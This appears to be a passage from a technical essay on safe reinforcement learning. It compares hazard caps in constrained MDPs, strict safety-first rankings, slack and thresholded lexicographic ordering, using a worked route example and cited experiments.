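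This defence is strong when the designer knows the start distribution, which is often easier to measure than a hazard. After 1,000 trips with equal shares, the designer would know the share from A to within about 3 percentage points. An error that large changes the average hazard of the policy for equal shares by about 0.0024. But the policy uses the whole budget, so any shift towards B takes it over the cap. The designer therefore needs a small margin and has to keep monitoring the mixture.

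Testing can conceal a shift of this kind. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that expected cost can only be estimated in practice, and estimates it by averaging over a finite number of evaluation episodes. That average depends on the start states used in the evaluation. If the designer also records the hazard from each start, they can reweight the results for any new mixture of those starts without further tests.

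The defence is weaker when different people bear the risk from different starts. If the same passengers begin at A on some days and at B on others, 0.09 is their own average risk per trip. If A and B are different towns, people in B face a hazard of 0.13 and don't benefit from the safer trips from A. If the operator then expands in A until 90 per cent of trips begin there, the best policy under the cap exposes people in B to a hazard of 0.20, though nothing about their own routes has changed. Haviv's complaint is the same, but concerns different branches of one journey rather than different starts.

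A safety-first ranking avoids this because its policy is the same for every mixture, but in this example that policy earns only 4. Capping the hazard from each start at its minimum plus a fixed slack also ensures that the treatment of B doesn't depend on the number of trips from A.

Whether the people at B may bear extra risk for the sake of the total is a moral question that no experiment can answer, but evidence could show how often the choice of constraint matters in practice. Over months of use, operators would need to record where episodes begin, the hazard from each start and who is exposed to it. They could then compare the best policy under an average cap with the best policy that meets a cap at every start. If the mixture of starts is stable and the same people use all of them, the average cap is the better choice. If the mixture drifts faster than the operator can retrain the agent,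 or if the excess hazard falls repeatedly on one group, the case for a cap at each start is much stronger. Tercan and Ozay drew their start distributions at random, so their tests cannot show which situation is more common.

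## Whether safety may be traded for reward

A cap and a safety-first ranking both rule out large hazards. If every trip begins at A and the threshold is 0.03, neither allows an overall hazard of 0.05, however much the fast route earns. They differ on hazards between the minimum of 0.01 and the threshold. The ranking allows none of that extra hazard for any reward, while the cap allows all of it for the smallest gain, so both rules lead to some choices that few people would defend.

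### The ranking and small differences in hazard

Suppose a new route from A has a hazard of 0.0101 and a reward of 1,000. An agent that ranks safety first keeps to the safe route, which has a hazard of 0.01 and a reward of 4. Over 10,000 trips, the new route would cause one more accident on average and earn almost ten million more in reward. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) call a strict order "too rigid" because it forbids taking a minimal risk even for a large saving.

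Under the ranking, reward matters only when hazards tie exactly. Some problems have many such ties, because routes may share one dangerous crossing and differ only in their harmless stretches, or may have no hazard at all. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the second case with a path-planning problem in which the risk is the share of the path inside an unsafe region. Many paths avoid the region, so they tie at zero risk, and the agent takes the shortest.

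A lexicographic ordering uses reward only to choose between equally safe policies, and such ties are rare if every action carries some hazard. A robot on public streets faces a slightly different danger on every street and at every hour, so safety alone may determine its whole policy. The robot would take a detour that added an hour to its trip if the detour were safer by one part in a million. If staying in its depot carried a hazard of 0.001 and every trip carried more, it would never leave.

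A strict ranking is also hard to apply when the agent has to estimate the hazards. Distinguishing a hazard of 0.01 from one of 0.0101 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level would take about 7.6 million trips on each route. If two routes both have a hazard of 0.01 and the agent tries each 1,000 times, it will count the same number of accidents on both only about 9 per cent of the time. Otherwise, a strict ranking of the estimates picks the route that happened to have fewer accidents, whatever the rewards. Learning algorithms for ranked objectives therefore need a tolerance for small differences, and an agent that uses one no longer follows the strict ranking.

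### The cap and small gains in reward

Now suppose that the fast route from A earns 4.001 instead of 10, and the threshold is 0.03. The best policy within the threshold still takes each route half the time. This raises the expected reward from 4 to 4.0005 and triples the hazard from 0.01 to 0.03. Over 10,000 trips, the agent gains 5 units of reward and causes 200 more accidents.

The agent has made no mistake, because a CMDP attaches no value to reducing hazard once the constraint holds. A designer could spot the problem from the Lagrange multiplier, which is now 0.025 per unit of hazard, compared with 150 when the fast route earned 10. The designer could respond by lowering the threshold, but would then be judging the hazard by an exchange rate that is not in the model.

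A designer could also put that rate into the model by keeping the cap and subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of hazard. With a penalty of 50 per unit, the fast route's extra hazard of 0.04 lowers its reward by 2. The agent would still use the budget when the fast route earns 6 more than the safe one, but not when it earns 0.001 more. This removes the absurd result, but it requires the designer to decide how much reward a unit of hazard is worth, which the cap was meant to avoid.

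### How mixing reverses a preference

Caps also conflict with Independence, the axiom that mixing two options equally with the same third option should not change which is better. At a threshold of 0.03, the fast route from A ranks below the safe one because its hazard of 0.05 exceeds the cap. Mixing each route equally with a hazard-free lottery worth 2 gives the fast mixture a hazard of 0.025 and a reward of 6, and the safe mixture a hazard of 0.005 and a reward of 3. Both mixtures meet the cap, so the fast one ranks higher for its greater reward. Mixing here brings an unacceptable option under the cap, whereas in Haviv's example it pushed an acceptable one over.

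The mixture is like a coin toss that decides whether a trip goes ahead or a customer cancels and pays a fee of 2. Before the toss, a designer applying the cap would plan to take the fast route. If the trip goes ahead, its hazard is 0.05, and a designer who applied the same cap then would switch to the safe route. The original plan is acceptable only if the possibility of cancellation still counts towards the trip's safety after the trip has gone ahead.

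An operator with a large fleet can defend the reversal because cancelled orders lower the total number of accidents. If customers cancel half of all orders, the fast plan causes 25 accidents per 1,000 orders, which is within a limit of 30. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) notes that Independence met with scepticism when von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed it. Violating Independence is a fault if the threshold expresses how bad an accident is, but not if it limits the total number of accidents.

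Bowling and colleagues conclude that a single reward can express a goal only if the goal satisfies the four axioms of expected utility and a fifth about how preferences carry over time. They claim that CMDPs can violate the Independence and Continuity axioms. In their example, an agent chooses L or R twice, and a second reward must average at least 0.

| Choices | Reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
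| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even mixture of RL and RR has an average reward of 0.5 and a second reward of 0, so it is feasible. It is therefore preferred to LL, which is infeasible because its second reward is −1. If each is then mixed half-and-half with RR, both results are feasible, but the one containing LL has the higher reward, 0.5 compared with 0.25. The preference has reversed, so this example violates Independence.

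The example for Continuity contains a mistake. It relies on RR being infeasible, but the table gives RR a second reward of 1. The example works if LR is used as the worst option instead, so the mistake does not undermine the general claim.

The running example also violates Continuity. At a threshold of 0.03, the even mix of routes from A is better than the safe route, which is better than the fast route. Continuity therefore requires some blend of the even mix and the fast route to be exactly as good as the safe route. No such blend exists. The even mix is better than the safe route, but adding any more of the fast route to it exceeds the threshold and makes it worse.

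Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward, defined on the same states and actions, can rank every policy in the same order as an objective that combines several rewards only if that objective amounts to a weighted sum of those rewards. They require the whole order to match because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly.

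Caps fail this test except when the constraint excludes no policy, when no policy does better than just meeting it, or when reward and safety rank all policies identically. At A with a threshold of 0.03, for example, policies improve as the share of fast trips rises to one half and get worse beyond it, whereas the expected value of a single reward can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay level as that share rises. Rankings also fail, apart from a few degenerate cases.

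Neither caps nor rankings allow a constant exchange rate between safety and reward, but rankings violate only Continuity, while caps also violate Independence. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup that a slightly weaker form of Independence is enough to guarantee a uniformly optimal policy in tree-shaped problems. A designer who needs one policy for every start therefore has a practical reason to care about Independence. However, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives, and a designer may accept occasional reversals to get a requirement that people can state and check.

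### Slack within the ranking

Wray and colleagues soften the ranking by allowing a small loss on the first objective to improve the second. With a slack of 0.001, an agent at A may use any route with a hazard of up to 0.011, so it takes the route with a hazard of 0.0101 and a reward of 1,000. It still rejects a route with a hazard of 0.0111, whatever the reward. The boundary has moved but is still sharp, and the designer has to choose where to put it.

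Slack also allows, as the cap does, more hazard in exchange for almost no extra reward. For example, a route with a hazard of 0.011 and a reward of 4.001 would replace the safe route. The table compares four rules when the agent may not randomise and has one alternative to the safe route. The penalty is 100 units of reward per unit of hazard.

| Alternative (hazard, reward) | Strict ranking | Slack of 0.001 | Cap of 0.03 | Fixed penalty |
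|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0101, 1,000 | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| 0.03, 4.001 | reject | reject | accept | reject |
| 0.05, 10 | reject | reject | reject | accept |

Treating hazards within 0.001 of each other as equal can also make the agent's preferences circular. Suppose three routes have hazards of 0.0100, 0.0108 and 0.0116 and rewards of 4, 5 and 6. The second beats the first, and the third beats the second, because in each pair the hazards count as equal and the later route has the higher reward. But the first beats the third, because its hazard is lower by 0.0016. Measuring the tolerance from the safest available route removes the circularity, and the agent then takes the second route. If the first route closes, however, the agent switches from the second to the third, although neither route has changed.

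In problems with many decisions, the designer also has to divide the slack among them. In each state, the algorithm of Wray and colleagues keeps the actions whose value on the first objective is within $\eta$ of the best, then uses the next objective to choose among them. If the total loss may not exceed $\delta$, they set

$$\eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta.$$

If each step loses at most $\eta$, the discounted losses add up to at most $\eta/(1-\gamma) = \delta$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a total slack of 0.02, each decision may add only 0.0002. For an undiscounted hazard, $\gamma = 1$ and the formula gives $\eta = 0$, so no slack is left. But if an episode has at most $T$ decisions, a designer can allow $\delta/T$ for each, much as Maeda and colleagues divide their accident limit over time steps.

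Dividing the total slack equally among decisions protects against an agent that uses its full allowance every time, but few agents need to. Suppose an episode has ten decisions, a total slack of 0.01, and one worthwhile shortcut that adds 0.01 to the hazard. Equal division allows 0.001 per decision, so the agent cannot take the shortcut even though the total would cover it. If the designer instead allows 0.01 at each decision, the agent can take the shortcut, but in another episode it could add up to 0.10 to the hazard.

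Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that slacks small enough for the guarantee are generally too tight to express what users want. They cite Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015), who argue that an algorithm that ignores the bound loses its guarantee but can still work well in practice.

Pineda and colleagues also proposed solving a ranking with slack as a series of CMDPs. With one hazard and one reward, this caps the hazard at its minimum plus the slack, so the agent can use all the slack on the one shortcut worth the extra hazard. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) describes the reverse conversion, from a CMDP to a sequence of ranked problems with slack. In the case of one hazard and one reward, a ranking with slack and a cap are interchangeable once the designer knows the minimal hazard.

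Dividing slack among states is still attractive in large problems because it needs less computation. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) describes local action restriction as a scalable approximation that replaces one global constraint with separate constraints on the states. The paper considers customers who rank monitoring, navigation and avoiding a region in different orders, each willing to give up a limited amount of one objective to improve another.

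### Slack on real roads

Wray and colleagues tested their method on road maps of ten American cities. The car can drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles an hour, and the driver may become tired along the way. While the driver is alert, the car minimises travel time, with a slack of 10 seconds that it can use to choose roads where it can drive itself. Once the driver is tired, reducing fatigue becomes the first priority.

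In an example from Boston, the car took a more direct route when the driver was alert and a longer, autonomous one when the driver was tired. On an ordinary processor, the computation took 1.1 to 4.4 times as long as it did for a weighted sum of the two objectives. The largest problem, New York, took about four and a half hours, but a graphics processor reduced this to under nine minutes.

The test shows that the method can handle maps of this size and that its routes look sensible. It did not measure accidents, and the 10 seconds of slack applied to time, not danger. The order of priorities can change with the state, which suggests a way to limit the use of slack. Wray and colleagues give the example of a factory that puts quality first at critical stages, with no slack, and puts cost first elsewhere, with some slack to improve time and quality.

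A designer who uses slack has to choose which objective comes first as well as how much slack to allow. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein put the agent's assigned task ahead of safety. Their agent may sacrifice only a stated amount of performance to avoid harmful side effects, which it learns about from feedback. This reduced the side effects in three test domains. At A, such an agent with a slack of 2 units of reward would keep to the fast route, because the safe route earns 6 less.

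### Thresholded lexicographic ordering

Another compromise keeps the ranking but treats all hazards below a threshold as equal. This is thresholded lexicographic ordering. For a hazard with threshold $d$, policy $\pi$ is better than $\pi'$ if

$$\max(h(\pi), d) < \max(h(\pi'), d),$$

or if these two numbers are equal and $\pi$ earns more reward. With a threshold of 0.03, all policies from A with a hazard of 0.03 or less tie on safety, and the even mix wins on reward. At B, no policy reaches 0.03, so the agent takes the safest route.

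Tercan and Prabhu use a journey to explain the difference between slack and a threshold. A traveller who uses slack asks for a journey at most 20 per cent longer than the fastest possible one, while a traveller who uses a threshold asks to arrive within 30 minutes. The second traveller does not need to know the fastest time, but may set a limit that no route can meet.

When there is one hazard and the threshold is feasible, thresholded ordering has the same best policy as a CMDP, so it has the same fault that an agent will use up the allowed hazard for any gain in reward. Its advantage is that it still defines a best policy when not every threshold is achievable. If fire matters more than collisions and no policy can meet both limits, the agent meets the fire limit first and then gets as close as it can to the collision limit.

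Tercan and Prabhu show how to solve such a problem with CMDPs. The designer adds the constraints one at a time in order of importance until the next one makes the problem infeasible. With $K$ objectives, this requires solving up to about $K$ CMDPs, or fewer with a binary search.

### Learning under thresholds

A common learning method, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ), estimates how well each action in a state will do on each objective. It keeps the actions that are good enough on the first objective and uses the next objective to choose among them. Tercan and Prabhu found that TLQ fails on a small maze where the agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles.

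Suppose the goal is worth 1, the threshold is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. An action that leads to the goal in four steps is worth $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, which is below the threshold, so the agent pursues the goal and ignores the bad tiles until the last step. Without discounting, every action from which the goal is still reachable is worth 1, including walking in circles. The agent can then avoid the bad tiles forever without reaching the goal. Tercan and Prabhu say that a uniform slack does not guarantee that the agent reaches the goal either.

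Tercan and Prabhu also cite earlier work by Vamplew and colleagues, in which TLQ failed when the first objective collected rewards or costs along the way. The method uses only future totals and ignores what the agent has already received, so it may also fail when the constraint limits the number of unsafe steps. Tercan and Prabhu cite a study of urban driving in which TLQ succeeded with a different kind of constraint, on a one-off hazard that ends the episode. But one success does not make the method reliable, and the endless switching that Lee and colleagues found arises with this kind of hazard.

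Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly. Their method improves the most important objective until it reaches its threshold, then works on the next while protecting the first. Like the method of Qiu and colleagues, it changes the direction of an update that would harm a higher-priority objective. It also keeps a margin, because a direction that leaves safety unchanged at first can still reduce it over a full step. For example, if safety is $-x^2-y^2$ and the policy is at $(1,0)$, the slope of safety in the $y$ direction is zero, but a step of 0.1 in that direction lowers safety from −1 to −1.01.

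They tested the method on two mazes, with ten training runs in each. A run succeeded if its policy met the objectives in 90 of 100 episodes.

| First objective | Second objective | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid penalties on bad tiles | Reach the end quickly | 7 of 10 |
| Reach the goal | Avoid bad tiles | 4 of 10 |

In a third test, the agent made five left-or-right choices in a branching tree to find a fruit with the required mixture of six nutrients. TLQ failed to find it, and so did the new method without a safety margin in its updates. With a suitable margin, the new method succeeded on average over three runs.

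These results show that thresholded problems on which TLQ fails are learnable, but three failures in ten and six in ten are poor results for small mazes. A designer would have to test each trained policy before using it. The method also requires the designer to choose the margin as well as the thresholds.

### Caution from checking every state

*Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains one neural network for each cost and combines them afterwards. At each step, the agent keeps the actions that appear to meet all the limits and picks the one with the lowest primary cost. If no action meets them all, it works on the most important limit it cannot meet.

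In the test, a cart had to balance a pole with as little force as possible. The first limit was on the share of time the pole spent more than 0.03 radians from upright, and the second was on the share of time the cart spent more than 0.1 metres from the centre, so neither limited the chance of ever leaving these ranges. The table gives averages over 100 episodes for each controller.

| Controller | Time outside position range | Time outside angle range | Average force (newtons) |
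|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises force only | 73.8% | 22.3% | 0.29 |
| Ranked, both limits 5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.39 |
| Ranked, both limits 15% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.17 |
| Fixed weights, tuned for 5% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.54 |

(The paper's text swaps the position and angle figures for the 15 per cent limits, but both are below 15 per cent either way.)

With limits of 5 per cent, the ranked controller used only about a tenth of the time it was allowed. According to the paper, the lexicographic approach is conservative because it checks the limits from every possible starting state, whereas the original CMDP limits only the average. This probably accounts for some of the unused allowance. Someone who objects to agents using their full allowance may welcome the caution, but a designer who chose 5 per cent deliberately gives up reward for more safety than they asked for.

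Loosening the limits to 15 per cent reduced the force by 16 per cent and required no retraining, so it is easy to see how much extra force a tighter limit requires. The controller with fixed weights needed a search to find them and would need another for each new limit. It also used more force, but according to the paper finer tuning could improve it, so the test is better evidence that the constrained controller is more convenient than that it controls better.

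### Outcomes that should have no price

The main reply in defence of the strict ranking is that some outcomes are so bad that no reward should count in their favour. On this view, all these compromises miss the ranking's purpose, because a designer who sets a slack or a threshold has already agreed to trade some safety for reward. Shakerinava and colleagues express this with their Safety First axiom, which makes the unsafe outcome infinitely bad. They suggest applying it to the control of AI systems, where the first priority might be to keep a system inside a sandbox (an isolated environment).

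The ranking suits the sandbox because ordinary work there may carry no modelled chance of escape, so many policies tie at zero and can be compared on reward. It is harder to apply when some hazard is unavoidable. People who say that no benefit justifies risking a life still drive to work, and an agent that followed this principle literally would stay in its depot because every trip carries some risk. A designer could restore the ties by treating any hazard below one in a billion as zero, but that figure would then be a threshold.

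Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where objectives cannot be traded off, and that such cases "may be less common in practice". Ranking objectives this way remains important in tasks where the agent can avoid the worst outcome completely and still do useful work.

Much of the remaining dispute is about what the people responsible for a hazard want, and they could be asked. The first question is whether they would accept a hazard of 0.0101 instead of 0.01 if the reward rose from 4 to 1,000. Anyone who says yes is willing to trade some safety for reward, so a strict ranking misrepresents their wishes. The second is whether they would let the hazard rise from 0.01 to 0.03 for an extra 0.0005 of reward. Anyone who says no wants more than a cap on the hazard. People who say yes to the first question and no to the second need a rule that includes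 an exchange rate between safety and reward, at least below the threshold. A third question, about the coin toss, would show whether they regard the threshold as a limit on the total or on each trip that goes ahead.

Engineers could supply the other half of the answer by measuring, for real tasks, how quickly reward rises just above the minimal hazard. At A, accepting an extra 0.001 of hazard raises reward by 0.15 units. If the gain is usually that small, a strict ranking gives up little reward and spares the designer from choosing a number. If a tiny increase in hazard often turns a useless agent into a useful one, few people will accept the ranking.
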